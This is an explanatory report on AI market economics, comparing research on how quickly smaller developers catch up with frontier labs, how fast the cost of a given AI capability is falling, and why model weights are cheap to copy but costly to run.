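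The slow rate might apply if leaders kept half of each year's gain to themselves. The fast rate is more plausible where followers can learn from the leaders' models. Neither rate applies to every capability, and the same developer might catch up quickly on a well-known coding test but slowly on something the leaders don't sell. Many followers don't have to train a model, since they can use a leader's model through a paid service or download an open-weight one.

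### Ceilings and markets where the winner takes all

Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one would hardly be worth more. An app's design can also impose a ceiling. For example, an app that accepts only a fixed list of voice commands doesn't improve when its model can recognize rarer words. In these cases the performance effect fades for the leader while the access effect continues, so followers catch up.

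A follower that matches the leader's performance may still struggle to win customers. The leader may have built its model into products people already use, which makes switching inconvenient. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google adding its chatbot to its search engine and office software. The leader may also have used its early profits to reach a scale that lowers its costs.

In zero-sum competition, the reward depends on beating an opponent, so even a tiny advantage can be valuable. A trading firm whose model reacts slightly faster may take most of the profit from a price difference. Smaller developers can compete more easily in specialized markets that the leaders neglect. By 2023, several had models that beat GPT-4 in niches such as finance but did much worse on general tests.

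### Measuring the "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tried to separate the effects of compute, shared methods and private ones in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (February 2026). They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Their regression was:

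ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

The left side is the log-odds of the model's score y, adjusted for guessing. Unlike the score itself, log-odds don't flatten out as the score approaches 100%. C is training compute, and β₀ sets the starting level. The period term measures how much better models with a given amount of compute became across the industry, and the developer term measures whether one company's models did better than others with the same compute and release period. The residual captures whatever is specific to a single model.

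The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that scored 50% would then score about 69%. Dividing any of the other effects by β gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. The period effect for the last nine months is 0.69, so shared methods had the same effect as 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute. This whole gain had already appeared by the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024.

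The differences between developers are larger, at up to 61-fold, but this figure compares the most efficient company with a group of small developers rather than with its main rivals. Microsoft and Nvidia rank highest, while DeepSeek is only 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so imprecise that these companies might be no more efficient than the small developers. The estimated differences between developers also include any benefit from distillation.

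Models from the same company also differ a lot. Among the main developers, a model at the 90th percentile turns compute into a score 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after adjusting for company and period. Different goals, training aimed at this kind of test, and failed experiments could all contribute.

Compute explains about a third of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to it. The best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30%. The best of the last period, GPT-4.5, scored 85% and used an estimated 5,000 times as much compute. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and company methods 0.3, while the residual, the part these factors don't explain, was 1.3 lower for GPT-4.5 than for Llama 2 70B.

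These shares depend heavily on the compute figures for a few models. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's compute, so the researchers used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which is 40 times the limit Kaplan gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. If the true number were a tenth of the estimate, compute would contribute about 2.1 rather than 2.9, still much more than any other factor.

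Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without these outside estimates, which left DeepSeek V3 as the best model. Compute then contributed 1.5 and shared methods 0.7. But they calculated compute as 6 × weights × training tokens, which gives DeepSeek V3 about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Scher's post uses an Epoch AI estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a later version of the same model. The figures probably differ because DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so counting all its weights overstates its compute. With the lower figure and the same β, compute would contribute only about 0.5, less than shared methods. Compute is plausibly important at the frontier, but the 80 to 90% estimate looks less certain than this robustness test suggests.

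Methods clearly mattered more below the frontier. By the end of the period, the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% needed about one-fiftieth as much compute as the first one had. Company-specific and shared methods contributed about equally to this reduction.

The data end in March 2025, before most of the growth in reinforcement learning and the sharp fall in pretraining loss in 2026. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models released before the cutoff because they lacked figures for the compute those models use while answering. Including the ten lowered the estimated share of frontier progress due to training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. That share would probably be lower for today's reasoning models.

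### Why a small budget may be enough

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small, constant budgets will eventually come close to the leaders even if the leaders' budgets grow exponentially. They call the cheap models "meek". The argument starts with the usual power law for loss, which has a floor L₀:

L = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

Both developers start with effective compute C₀. Shared progress in hardware and algorithms multiplies it by s every year, and the leader also increases its spending by a factor of g. After t years, the gap between their losses is:

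gap = A × C₀^(−α) × [s^(−αt) − (s × g)^(−αt)]

The gap starts at zero and grows while the leader's loss falls faster than the follower's. Both terms in the brackets shrink toward zero, so the gap eventually has to close. The leader gets near the floor first, after which more compute hardly helps, while the follower continues to approach it.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use an exponent of 0.155. They set shared progress at 2.8 × 1.4 = 3.9-fold a year and growth in the leader's spending at 3.6-fold a year. In their example, both developers start with a budget of $1,000, roughly the position in 2017. The table applies their formula.

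| Year | Leader's budget | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years. With the smaller exponent that Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020, it peaks after about a decade, so the timing of the peak is much less certain than the eventual convergence.

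Measured in years, the same follower falls further behind. It reaches the leader's year-3 loss in about year 6 and the leader's year-10 loss in about year 19. For the same two developers, Pilz and colleagues would see a growing lead, while Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson see a closing gap.

The researchers call their evidence from real models inconclusive. On MMLU-Pro, models that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best models available, but the gap stayed constant or widened for models with a fixed number of weights.

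### Does a small gap in loss matter?

Customers usually want something other than accurate text prediction, so Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson used an S-shaped curve to convert loss into scores on MMLU, an older version of the same exam. The gap again grew and then closed, but the leader's advantage lasted longer if a task required several correct answers in a row.

They were less sure about models trained with reinforcement learning or on data they generate themselves, because these models can go beyond imitating human text. A tiny difference in average loss can also accompany a big difference in skill. For example, very few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that can do arithmetic may have only a slightly lower loss than one that can't.

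*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same MIT group, shows which measures of performance converge. If a measure has an upper limit and keeps improving with compute, the gap between two developers always closes, because both approach the same limit. Without an upper limit, and assuming reasonably smooth growth, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute. Few useful measures grow that slowly.

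A performance measure may have a limit only because of how it is expressed. Suppose a leader's model makes an error in 0.1% of steps and a follower's in 1%. Their accuracies, 99.9% and 99%, look similar. But if a single error makes a task fail, the leader has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps and the follower only 69. If both reduce their error rates tenfold, the gap in accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points, but the number of steps they have a 50% chance of completing rises to about 6,900 for the leader and 693 for the follower.

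Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. They assume that the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months and that a follower with a constant budget moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. Both start at GPT-4's level in March 2023. The results below are not a forecast.

| | Leader, year 5 | Follower, year 5 | Leader, year 10 | Follower, year 10 |
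|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |
| Success on 4-minute tasks | 99.6% | 96% | almost 100% | 99.7% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 87% | 41% | 99.9% | 92% |

By year 5, a customer with four-minute tasks would barely notice the difference between the leader's model and a follower's. For four-hour tasks, the leader's model is more than twice as likely to succeed in year 5, but most of the gap has closed by year 10. For a customer who wants to hand over the longest possible project, the leader's advantage grows the whole time.

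In chess, for example, the best programs may continue to improve with more compute, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. The extra compute still helps a program win tournaments against other programs, but it gives no advantage to a person who only wants a strong opponent.

### What scale-dependent gains mean for small developers

All these calculations apply the same algorithmic gain at every compute budget, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the biggest gains grow with compute. At 10¹⁶ operations, better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) would provide.

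A follower with a constant budget might therefore gain less than the commonly quoted 3-fold a year. Its gain could be closer to the 1.5-fold row in the earlier table, in which case the delay for the $100 million developer would be about three years rather than 1.6.

But "small" in these experiments means very small. At the 10¹⁷ operations per dollar that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume, $1 million buys 10²³ operations, several times as many as were used to train the notable 2023 model to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves. A company with that budget gets most of the benefit of the Transformer. The disadvantage is more serious for students and hobbyists, and it would be for any smaller developer if the next major method only worked well with budgets of billions of dollars.

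Scale-dependent gains could also affect the regression by Mertens and colleagues. If a method helps large runs more, β should rise over time, and the regression would attribute to compute some gains that came from better methods. They tested for this and found a rise from 0.64 to 0.80, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish it from no change. Even a precise test on models released since 2022, nearly all of them Transformers, would miss the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found.

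### Where the accounts conflict

Pilz and colleagues, Mertens and colleagues, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson all expect that existing capabilities will become available to developers with less money, and that the developers with the most compute will usually reach new capabilities first. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether that lead lasts comes from their choice of units.

In the regression, if a leader always has 1,000 times as much compute as a follower and all else is equal, its log-odds are higher by 3 × 0.79 = 2.4. This puts the leader at about 91% when the follower scores 50%, and at 99.5% when the follower scores 95%. The regression therefore supports both the claim that compute gives a lasting advantage and the claim that scores converge.

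The accounts conflict over private methods. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume that every developer benefits equally from algorithmic progress, whereas Mertens and colleagues find that company-specific methods matter about as much as shared ones for small, efficient models. Secrecy would slow the followers, although Fogelson and colleagues point out that the gap on a measure with an upper limit still closes eventually as long as some progress is shared. That could take a long time, so the result is little help to a company choosing a model this year.

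Researchers also differ on whether a country or company can keep its lead by spending more. Mertens and colleagues think developers without access to rapidly growing compute will probably fall behind at the frontier. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson doubt that money alone can protect a lead in the long run. The first view seems stronger for long projects and direct competition, where a better model continues to be worth more. The second fits jobs with a clear standard of "good enough", such as sorting routine documents, because followers who reach that standard can still do the job even if the leader improves further.

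## How fast is the price of using a given capability falling?

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI report by David Roodman and Luke Emberson. Other recent estimates range from less than twofold to 30-fold a year, largely because researchers mean different things by "price".

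### Four prices

A model's list price is what its seller charges for a million tokens. The price per token at fixed quality is what a buyer pays for a million tokens from any model that reaches a given score. The cost per task at fixed quality also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and reasoning models can generate thousands before they answer. The cost of running the best model is measured on whichever model is best at the time, so quality rises along with cost.

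Suppose model A was the best available last year. This year, model B matches A's score at a lower price per token but uses more tokens to reason, and model C beats both.

| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price of A per million tokens | $10 | $10 | None |
| Price per million tokens at A's score | $10 (A) | $2 (B) | 5 times cheaper |
| Cost per question at A's score | 2 cents (A, 2,000 tokens) | 1.2 cents (B, 6,000 tokens) | 1.7 times cheaper |
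| Cost per question with the best model | 2 cents (A) | 30 cents (C, 20,000 tokens at $15 per million) | 15 times dearer |

Early studies mostly measured the second row. The price of a million tokens from a model at GPT-3.5's level fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index (cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*). That is about 19-fold a year. A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold across all the scores it examined. These figures can overstate the savings if the newer, cheaper model needs more tokens for each answer.

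### The cheapest way to reach a score

Roodman and Emberson instead measured the cost per question on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For a given score and date, they looked for the cheapest way to reach that score across all models, reasoning settings and token budgets. This allows for buyers who switch to a new model or reduce the reasoning setting on the same model.

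On average, this lowest cost fell 47% a quarter. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 13 in a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079), so a job that cost $1 would cost about 8 cents a year later.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report, Roodman and Bye (2026) write that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on tests using game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics tests. They also compare AI with earlier technologies. For example, AI's price fell 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries, which became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. At a rate of 13-fold a year, AI becomes 100 times cheaper in under two years.

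The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. The cost initially drops 66% a quarter, a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the decline has slowed to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for something nobody else offers, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

### Why one example fell 725-fold

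In Roodman and Bye's most striking example, the price fell much faster than their average rate. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price had fallen 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year. At their average rate, it would have fallen about 47-fold over 18 months.

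How recently models first reached the score explains part of the difference. A score this high was probably new, or nearly new, when o3 came out, so the comparison covers the period when costs fall fastest. If the quarterly decline slows steadily from 66% to 32% over two years, the cost falls about 136-fold in the first 18 months.

That leaves another factor of five. Costs fall in steps as new models arrive, and this comparison ends just as a very cheap one came out. A pair of models chosen to illustrate a trend can easily show a much bigger fall than the trend itself. (Tom's Hardware gives the required score as 81.25% rather than 75%. The two figures agree if Epoch AI adjusted for guessing on questions with four options, since 81.25% is three quarters of the way from 25% to 100%.)

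Costs also fell quickly on benchmarks other than Epoch AI's. In CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, Benjamin Dichter estimated in August 2026 that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. He used costs per task measured by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices.

### Algorithms, chips and competition

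A falling price can mean that answers have become cheaper to produce or that sellers have accepted a smaller margin. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the two. They first measured the total decline by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them at the time. They then fitted this equation for each benchmark:

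log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + error

Here t is time in years, and the logit is the log-odds of a correct answer. The coefficient β₂ measures how the cost changes each year at a constant score. If β₂ is −1.95, for example, the cost falls by a factor of about seven (e^1.95) every year.

From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of a given level of performance fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The average decline was similar on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, but that estimate is much less certain because it covers only 19 models, compared with 93 for GPQA Diamond.

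These rates apply to models that offered good value when they came out. The researchers dropped any model if an earlier one scored better at a lower cost. When they included every model, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two, perhaps because some developers aimed for speed or for skills that these benchmarks don't test.

To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of serving them. Dividing the price decline for open-weight models by the improvement in hardware leaves the contribution of algorithms. Dividing the price decline for closed models by the decline for open-weight models gives the contribution of competition.

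Suppose that closed models get 6 times cheaper in a year, open-weight models get 4.2 times cheaper, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation:

- Algorithms: 4.2 / 1.4 = 3
- Hardware: 1.4
- Competition: 6 / 4.2 = 1.43

The three factors multiply to 6. Gundlach and colleagues' actual estimate for algorithms was also about 3-fold a year, more than either hardware or competition contributed. That rate is close to common estimates of how fast training efficiency improves.

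"Algorithms" here means everything left over after the other two adjustments, including better training data, distillation and designs that use only part of a network for each token. The result also depends on the assumed rate of hardware improvement. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, and using that figure would lower the 3 in the example to 2.8. Nearly all of that improvement came after mid-2024, so hardware may have improved faster than 49% a year during the months of the study, which would lower the estimate of algorithmic progress. But providers also serve models on chips they bought years ago, which would raise the estimate.

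Price forecasts depend on how much of the decline comes from competition and how much from technical progress. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that competition can only push prices down to the competitive level, while technical progress could continue for longer.

### New sellers and the gap between open and closed models

The calculation also assumes that margins on open-weight models stayed about the same. They may well have shrunk, because the number of inference providers more than tripled during 2025. If so, competition caused some of the decline that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms.

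Demirer and colleagues also found that new models and creators entered the market rapidly. Between January and December 2025, the number of available models rose from 253 to 651, and the number of creators from 43 to 85. Most of the new creators specialized in open-weight models, while the number of companies making closed models hardly changed.

Open-weight models were about 90% cheaper at the same benchmark level, so a customer could get the equivalent of about 11 months of progress at Epoch AI's average rate immediately by switching to one. Yet most customers didn't switch. More than half of the firms in Demirer and colleagues' data used a single model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their work to one model.

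Customers may stay with closed models partly because these models differ in ways that benchmarks miss. A new model in Anthropic's Sonnet series mainly took customers from older Sonnet models and had little effect on demand for rivals' models. The most accurate models were also mostly closed in Gundlach and colleagues' data for November 2025, though open-weight models were usually the best value at low and medium cost.

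Many customers spent the savings on better models. Models as good as the best of 2023 became about 1,000 times cheaper, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant. Programmers mostly chose models near the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much less capable ones. A company's AI bill can therefore stay the same or grow even as every capability it used last year gets cheaper.

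### The best models cost more to run

The price of reaching a fixed score fell, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The leading models had become bigger and reasoned at greater length. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Part of the progress on benchmarks therefore came from spending more on each answer. To find out how much, Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores rose over time, then repeated the estimate with the cost of running the benchmark held constant. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose about half as fast at constant cost. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and software. The researchers suggest reinforcement learning may have improved those skills without directly raising the cost of an answer.

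Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, was more optimistic about progress at limited cost. It found that capability kept doubling about every three months even when it excluded models above a strict cost limit. But the limit might look easier to meet than it is, because models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

Token prices and the cost of a task can move in opposite directions, as prices in September 2026 show. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic charged 75% less than before for storing text that a model will reuse. Even so, the model cost $3.69 per task on Artificial Analysis's main test, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5, because its reasoning and answers cost more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost less than a third as much as Fable 5.1 and scored 61 at its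 highest setting, five points below Fable 5.1.

### A price index for all the models on sale

Studies of the cheapest way to get a given capability describe the best deal available, but a statistical agency measuring inflation needs to follow the whole market. Agencies often use a matched-model index, which tracks each product's own price from month to month and averages the changes. This works badly for AI because the index doesn't move when a much better model arrives at the same price as an old one, even though buyers get more for their money.

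A hedonic index adjusts for quality by estimating how prices vary with it. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built one from 21,024 list prices, using 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate each model's capability. The underlying regression is:

log(price per token) = α + β × capability + δₜ + error

The coefficient β shows how much more sellers charge for a more capable model. The term δₜ is the price level in month t after adjusting for capability, and it changes as follows:

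change in δ = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their average capability also rose, which added 0.58 a year at the prices sellers charged for capability. The quality-adjusted log price therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year. Since e^(−0.51) is 0.60, the quality-adjusted price fell 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or 1.7-fold. The matched-model index fell only 7% a year.

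Nearly all of the difference arose in the few months when cheap new models appeared. February and September 2025 account for half of the total decline. DeepSeek-R1 contributed most to the February drop, and the September drop came mostly from GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. The prices of existing models barely changed in either month. The quality-adjusted index didn't fall from January to July 2026, although the interval for those months includes a modest decline.

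The first version of the paper gave a faster rate of decline, 0.73 a year in logs, because it included August 2026. Zhu took that month's prices from live websites and all the earlier ones from archived pages. Almost all the listings changed when the source changed, but the typical model available in both July and August kept the same price. The revised version leaves August out of the main estimate.

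Benchmark quality is a more serious problem. Zhu used ten benchmarks to place older and newer models on one scale. Six of the nine that Zhu could test worked differently for models released in different years, as one would expect if some developers had trained on the questions. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it lowered the estimated decline from 0.51 to 0.34 a year, and the new interval included zero. With another way of handling measurement error, removing them lowered the estimate from 0.89 to 0.38. The estimates changed more than the ranking because a price index depends on how much better one model is than another, not just on which is better.

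### Why the estimates differ so much

The table puts the main results in the same form.

| What the researchers measured | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| List prices of existing models (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 times cheaper |
| Price per token at fixed quality, all models (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times cheaper |
| Cost per question at a fixed score, good-value models (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
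| Cost per question at a fixed score, cheapest route (Roodman) | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times cheaper |
| Cost of running the best models (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3 to 18 times dearer |

The gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold doesn't seem to be mainly due to the periods covered. The 725-fold example covers almost the same months as Zhu's index. An OECD index that Zhu cites starts in 2023, as Epoch AI's data does, but fell only about 2.4-fold a year up to January 2025.

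The choice of models explains some of the difference. Zhu gives every listing similar weight regardless of how many people buy from it, while Roodman and Emberson track only the cheapest way to get a given capability. But even when Zhu tracked the cheapest model above a fixed capability level, the price per token fell only 1.6-fold a year for a middling level and 2.3-fold for a higher one.

Weighting models by use makes a bigger difference, at least in the one sample where Zhu could test it. For 56 models with OpenRouter usage data in 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year with equal weights and about 22-fold when weighted by use. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure lies between the two. The sample covers only one year and one marketplace, and Zhu used a different version of the regression for it, so we can't tell from this result how weighting would change the main index.

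Epoch AI also counts the tokens needed for each answer, which Zhu's main index leaves out. If a newer model reaches the same score with less reasoning, the cost of answering a question falls faster than the price of a token. This would explain the whole difference between 2.3-fold and 13-fold only if the number of tokens per question fell by a factor of about 5.7 every year.

Zhu also tried to measure the cost per task, but the results were inconclusive. One version of the index fell by 0.48 a year in logs, two others rose by 0.31 and 0.79, and all three had intervals that included zero. Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply that count to every earlier month. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. The results don't establish that the cost of a completed task fell, but they can't rule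 out Epoch AI's figure either.

The estimates for 2026 are especially hard to reconcile. Zhu's index stopped falling in January, while Dichter thought the decline was accelerating. Monthly token counts would help determine whether models had started using fewer tokens or only the cheapest models had improved.

Epoch AI's estimate is more useful for a company that needs a known score at the lowest cost. Zhu's more closely reflects how list prices have changed across the market. Neither gives the average price customers paid, since large buyers often negotiate discounts that sellers don't publish.

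### Price and production cost

The price of a task is the product of three things:

price per task = cost of serving a token × tokens per task × (price / cost)

The last factor is the seller's markup, which can hide a change in production cost. If a seller keeps its prices the same for a year while its serving costs fall from 90 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 cents, the cost of serving a token falls sixfold, but customers don't benefit. The seller's markup factor rises from 1.1 to 6.7 instead.

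The opposite happens when a seller charges less than an answer costs to produce. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, suggested that investors' willingness to cover losses explains part of the fall in AI prices, and that adding those losses back would make the decline look slower. Prices that depend on such subsidies could rise again when investors want a return. But a subsidy speeds up the measured decline only while it grows relative to cost. If a company always charges half its costs, its prices and costs fall at the same rate.

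Because new capabilities sell at a premium, falling prices can also overstate how fast production costs are falling. Suppose a new capability costs $1 to produce and sells for $10. A year later it costs 50 cents to produce, and competition has brought the price down to 60 cents. The price has fallen about 17-fold, but the production cost has fallen only twofold. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* makes a similar point about Epoch AI's results. A shrinking premium could explain much of the very fast decline in the first months after a score is reached, but it can't keep prices falling 13-fold a year for long.

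Training for particular benchmarks can also distort these estimates, because it can lower the price of achieving a given score without lowering the price of the underlying skill. Epoch AI's researchers concluded that this couldn't explain the whole decline in price, but Zhu's results show that a few suspect benchmarks can considerably change the estimated rate of decline.

Even an accurate cost per benchmark question excludes what a business spends on checking and correcting answers. Suppose an AI system costs $1 per attempt at a job and succeeds half the time, and checking each attempt takes $4 of a person's time. A completed job then costs ($1 + $4) / 0.5 = $10. If the AI becomes 13 times cheaper but no more reliable, its price falls by 92%, but a completed job still costs about $8.15, a saving of less than 19%.

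## How does a capability made of software spread differently from a physical good?

Anyone who has a trained model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, while every extra car needs its own steel and factory time. Dozens of companies can therefore become able to supply an AI capability on the same day. But running the copies takes chips, memory and power, and customers need time to find out what a new model is good for, so use of the capability spreads more like use of an ordinary product.

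### Rivalry and excludability

Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents anyone else's, as with a sandwich, and non-rival if any number of people can use it at once, as with a recipe. It is excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) treats rivalry as purely technological, whereas excludability depends on both technology and the law. Copyright or encryption can make a computer program excludable, but the program remains non-rival.

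Romer contrasts a design with a skill such as addition. A person who can add can only work in one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A design isn't tied to anyone's body, so a firm can use it in any number of factories.

| | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| Published algorithm | No | Hardly, unless a patent covers it |
| Secret algorithm | No | Yes, until it leaks or someone rediscovers it |
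| Model weights | No | Yes while private; after release, only through the license |
| An hour on a chip | Yes | Yes |

Firms can rarely keep what they know completely secret. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) argued that a firm can't use information productively without revealing at least part of it. For example, a developer that sells a model able to read a million tokens at once shows its competitors that such a model is possible.

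### Fixed and running costs

A developer's average cost per answer is:

average cost = F/Q + c

F is the fixed cost of developing and training the model, Q is the number of answers it produces before something replaces it, and c is the cost of chip time and power for one more answer.

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and 1 cent to run for each answer, while a bicycle costs $10 million to design and $200 to make, including materials, labor and a share of the factory.

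| Sales | Average cost of an AI answer | Average cost of a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million answers or 100,000 bicycles | $1.01 | $300 |
| 1 billion answers or 1 million bicycles | $0.11 | $210 |
| 10 billion answers or 10 million bicycles | $0.02 | $201 |

Selling a hundred times as much reduces the average cost of an answer by 98%, but that of a bicycle by only a third.

The bicycle's design is non-rival too. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours designing a disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory where 100 workers make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If it also spends twice as long on the design and gets a drive with 50% more storage, it produces three times as much total storage from twice the inputs. AI developers benefit from scale in the same way, but the fixed part is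 usually a much larger share of their costs.

The LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* uses the price of chips to estimate the cost of running a model. For each token it reads, a model performs about two operations per active weight (a weight it uses for that token). A model with a trillion active weights can read a million tokens for about 40 cents on Nvidia GB200 chips that cost $4.30 an hour and run at 60% of peak speed. Writing tokens costs more than reading them, because a model has to produce them one after another.

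### Why the price has to exceed the running cost

If competition pushed the price in the example down to 1 cent per answer, sales would pay for the chips and power but none of the $100 million spent on training, no matter how many answers the developer sold. At 2 cents, the developer would break even after 10 billion answers.

The first developer may not have time to sell that many answers. Suppose a competitor can match the model after a year for $10 million, using better methods. If the first developer sells 2 billion answers in that year, it has to charge 6 cents each to recover its training cost before the price drops. If the competitor arrives after three months, when the first developer has sold only 500 million answers, it has to charge 21 cents each. A developer that expects that it can't charge this much has little commercial reason to train the model.

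Romer concludes that firms which pay for their own research can't survive in a market where everyone takes the price as given, because they need some power to charge more than the running cost. Arrow observed that society gains most from existing knowledge if everyone can use it for free, but then nobody earns anything by creating it. Property rights reward the inventor by keeping some users out. For an existing AI model, the most efficient price would be the running cost, c, rather than zero, because each answer uses chip time.

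OpenAI's finances show both parts of the formula. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimated that the company took in about $6 billion while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025, and spent about $4 billion on inference. That left about $2 billion, compared with about $5 billion spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover the $5 billion, but it replaced GPT-5 after four. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the model within three months.

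Assigning research costs to one model is somewhat arbitrary, since later models build on the same work. Between 40% and 50% of OpenAI's inference spending went to free users, so the margin on paying customers was higher than these totals suggest. Anthropic projected an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026, about 5% of its revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Companies normally subtract research costs when they calculate operating profit, so strong demand may allow a developer to cover F even if it releases new models frequently.

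Developers can also pay for training with money from investors, advertising or other products, so the risk of being copied reduces their incentive to train models but does not necessarily remove it.

### Kimi K3 is easier to copy than to run

In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, one of the most capable open-weight models at the time. The weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD (2026), which makes chips that can run the model. They would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive and take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection.

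Running the model is much harder. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them divided among 896 groups called experts. It uses only 16 experts for each token, which reduces the number of active weights to about 103 billion. This saves computation but not memory, because different tokens use different experts and the chips have to keep all of them in fast memory.

AMD fitted Kimi K3 onto eight of its MI355X chips, each with 288 gibibytes of memory. Each chip's share of the weights, plus the working data for a single million-token text, takes up about 205 gibibytes. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of the popular model-serving program vLLM, the model barely fits on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the earlier B200s. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more chips with fast connections between them, because inference is more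 efficient on a large group.

Many people who can download the model can't run it because of the chips' cost and power use. At $4.30 per chip-hour, running 16 chips for a year costs about $600,000, and running 64 costs about $2.4 million. The LessWrong post's figures also imply that each chip draws about 2.5 kilowatts, so 64 would draw about 160 kilowatts.

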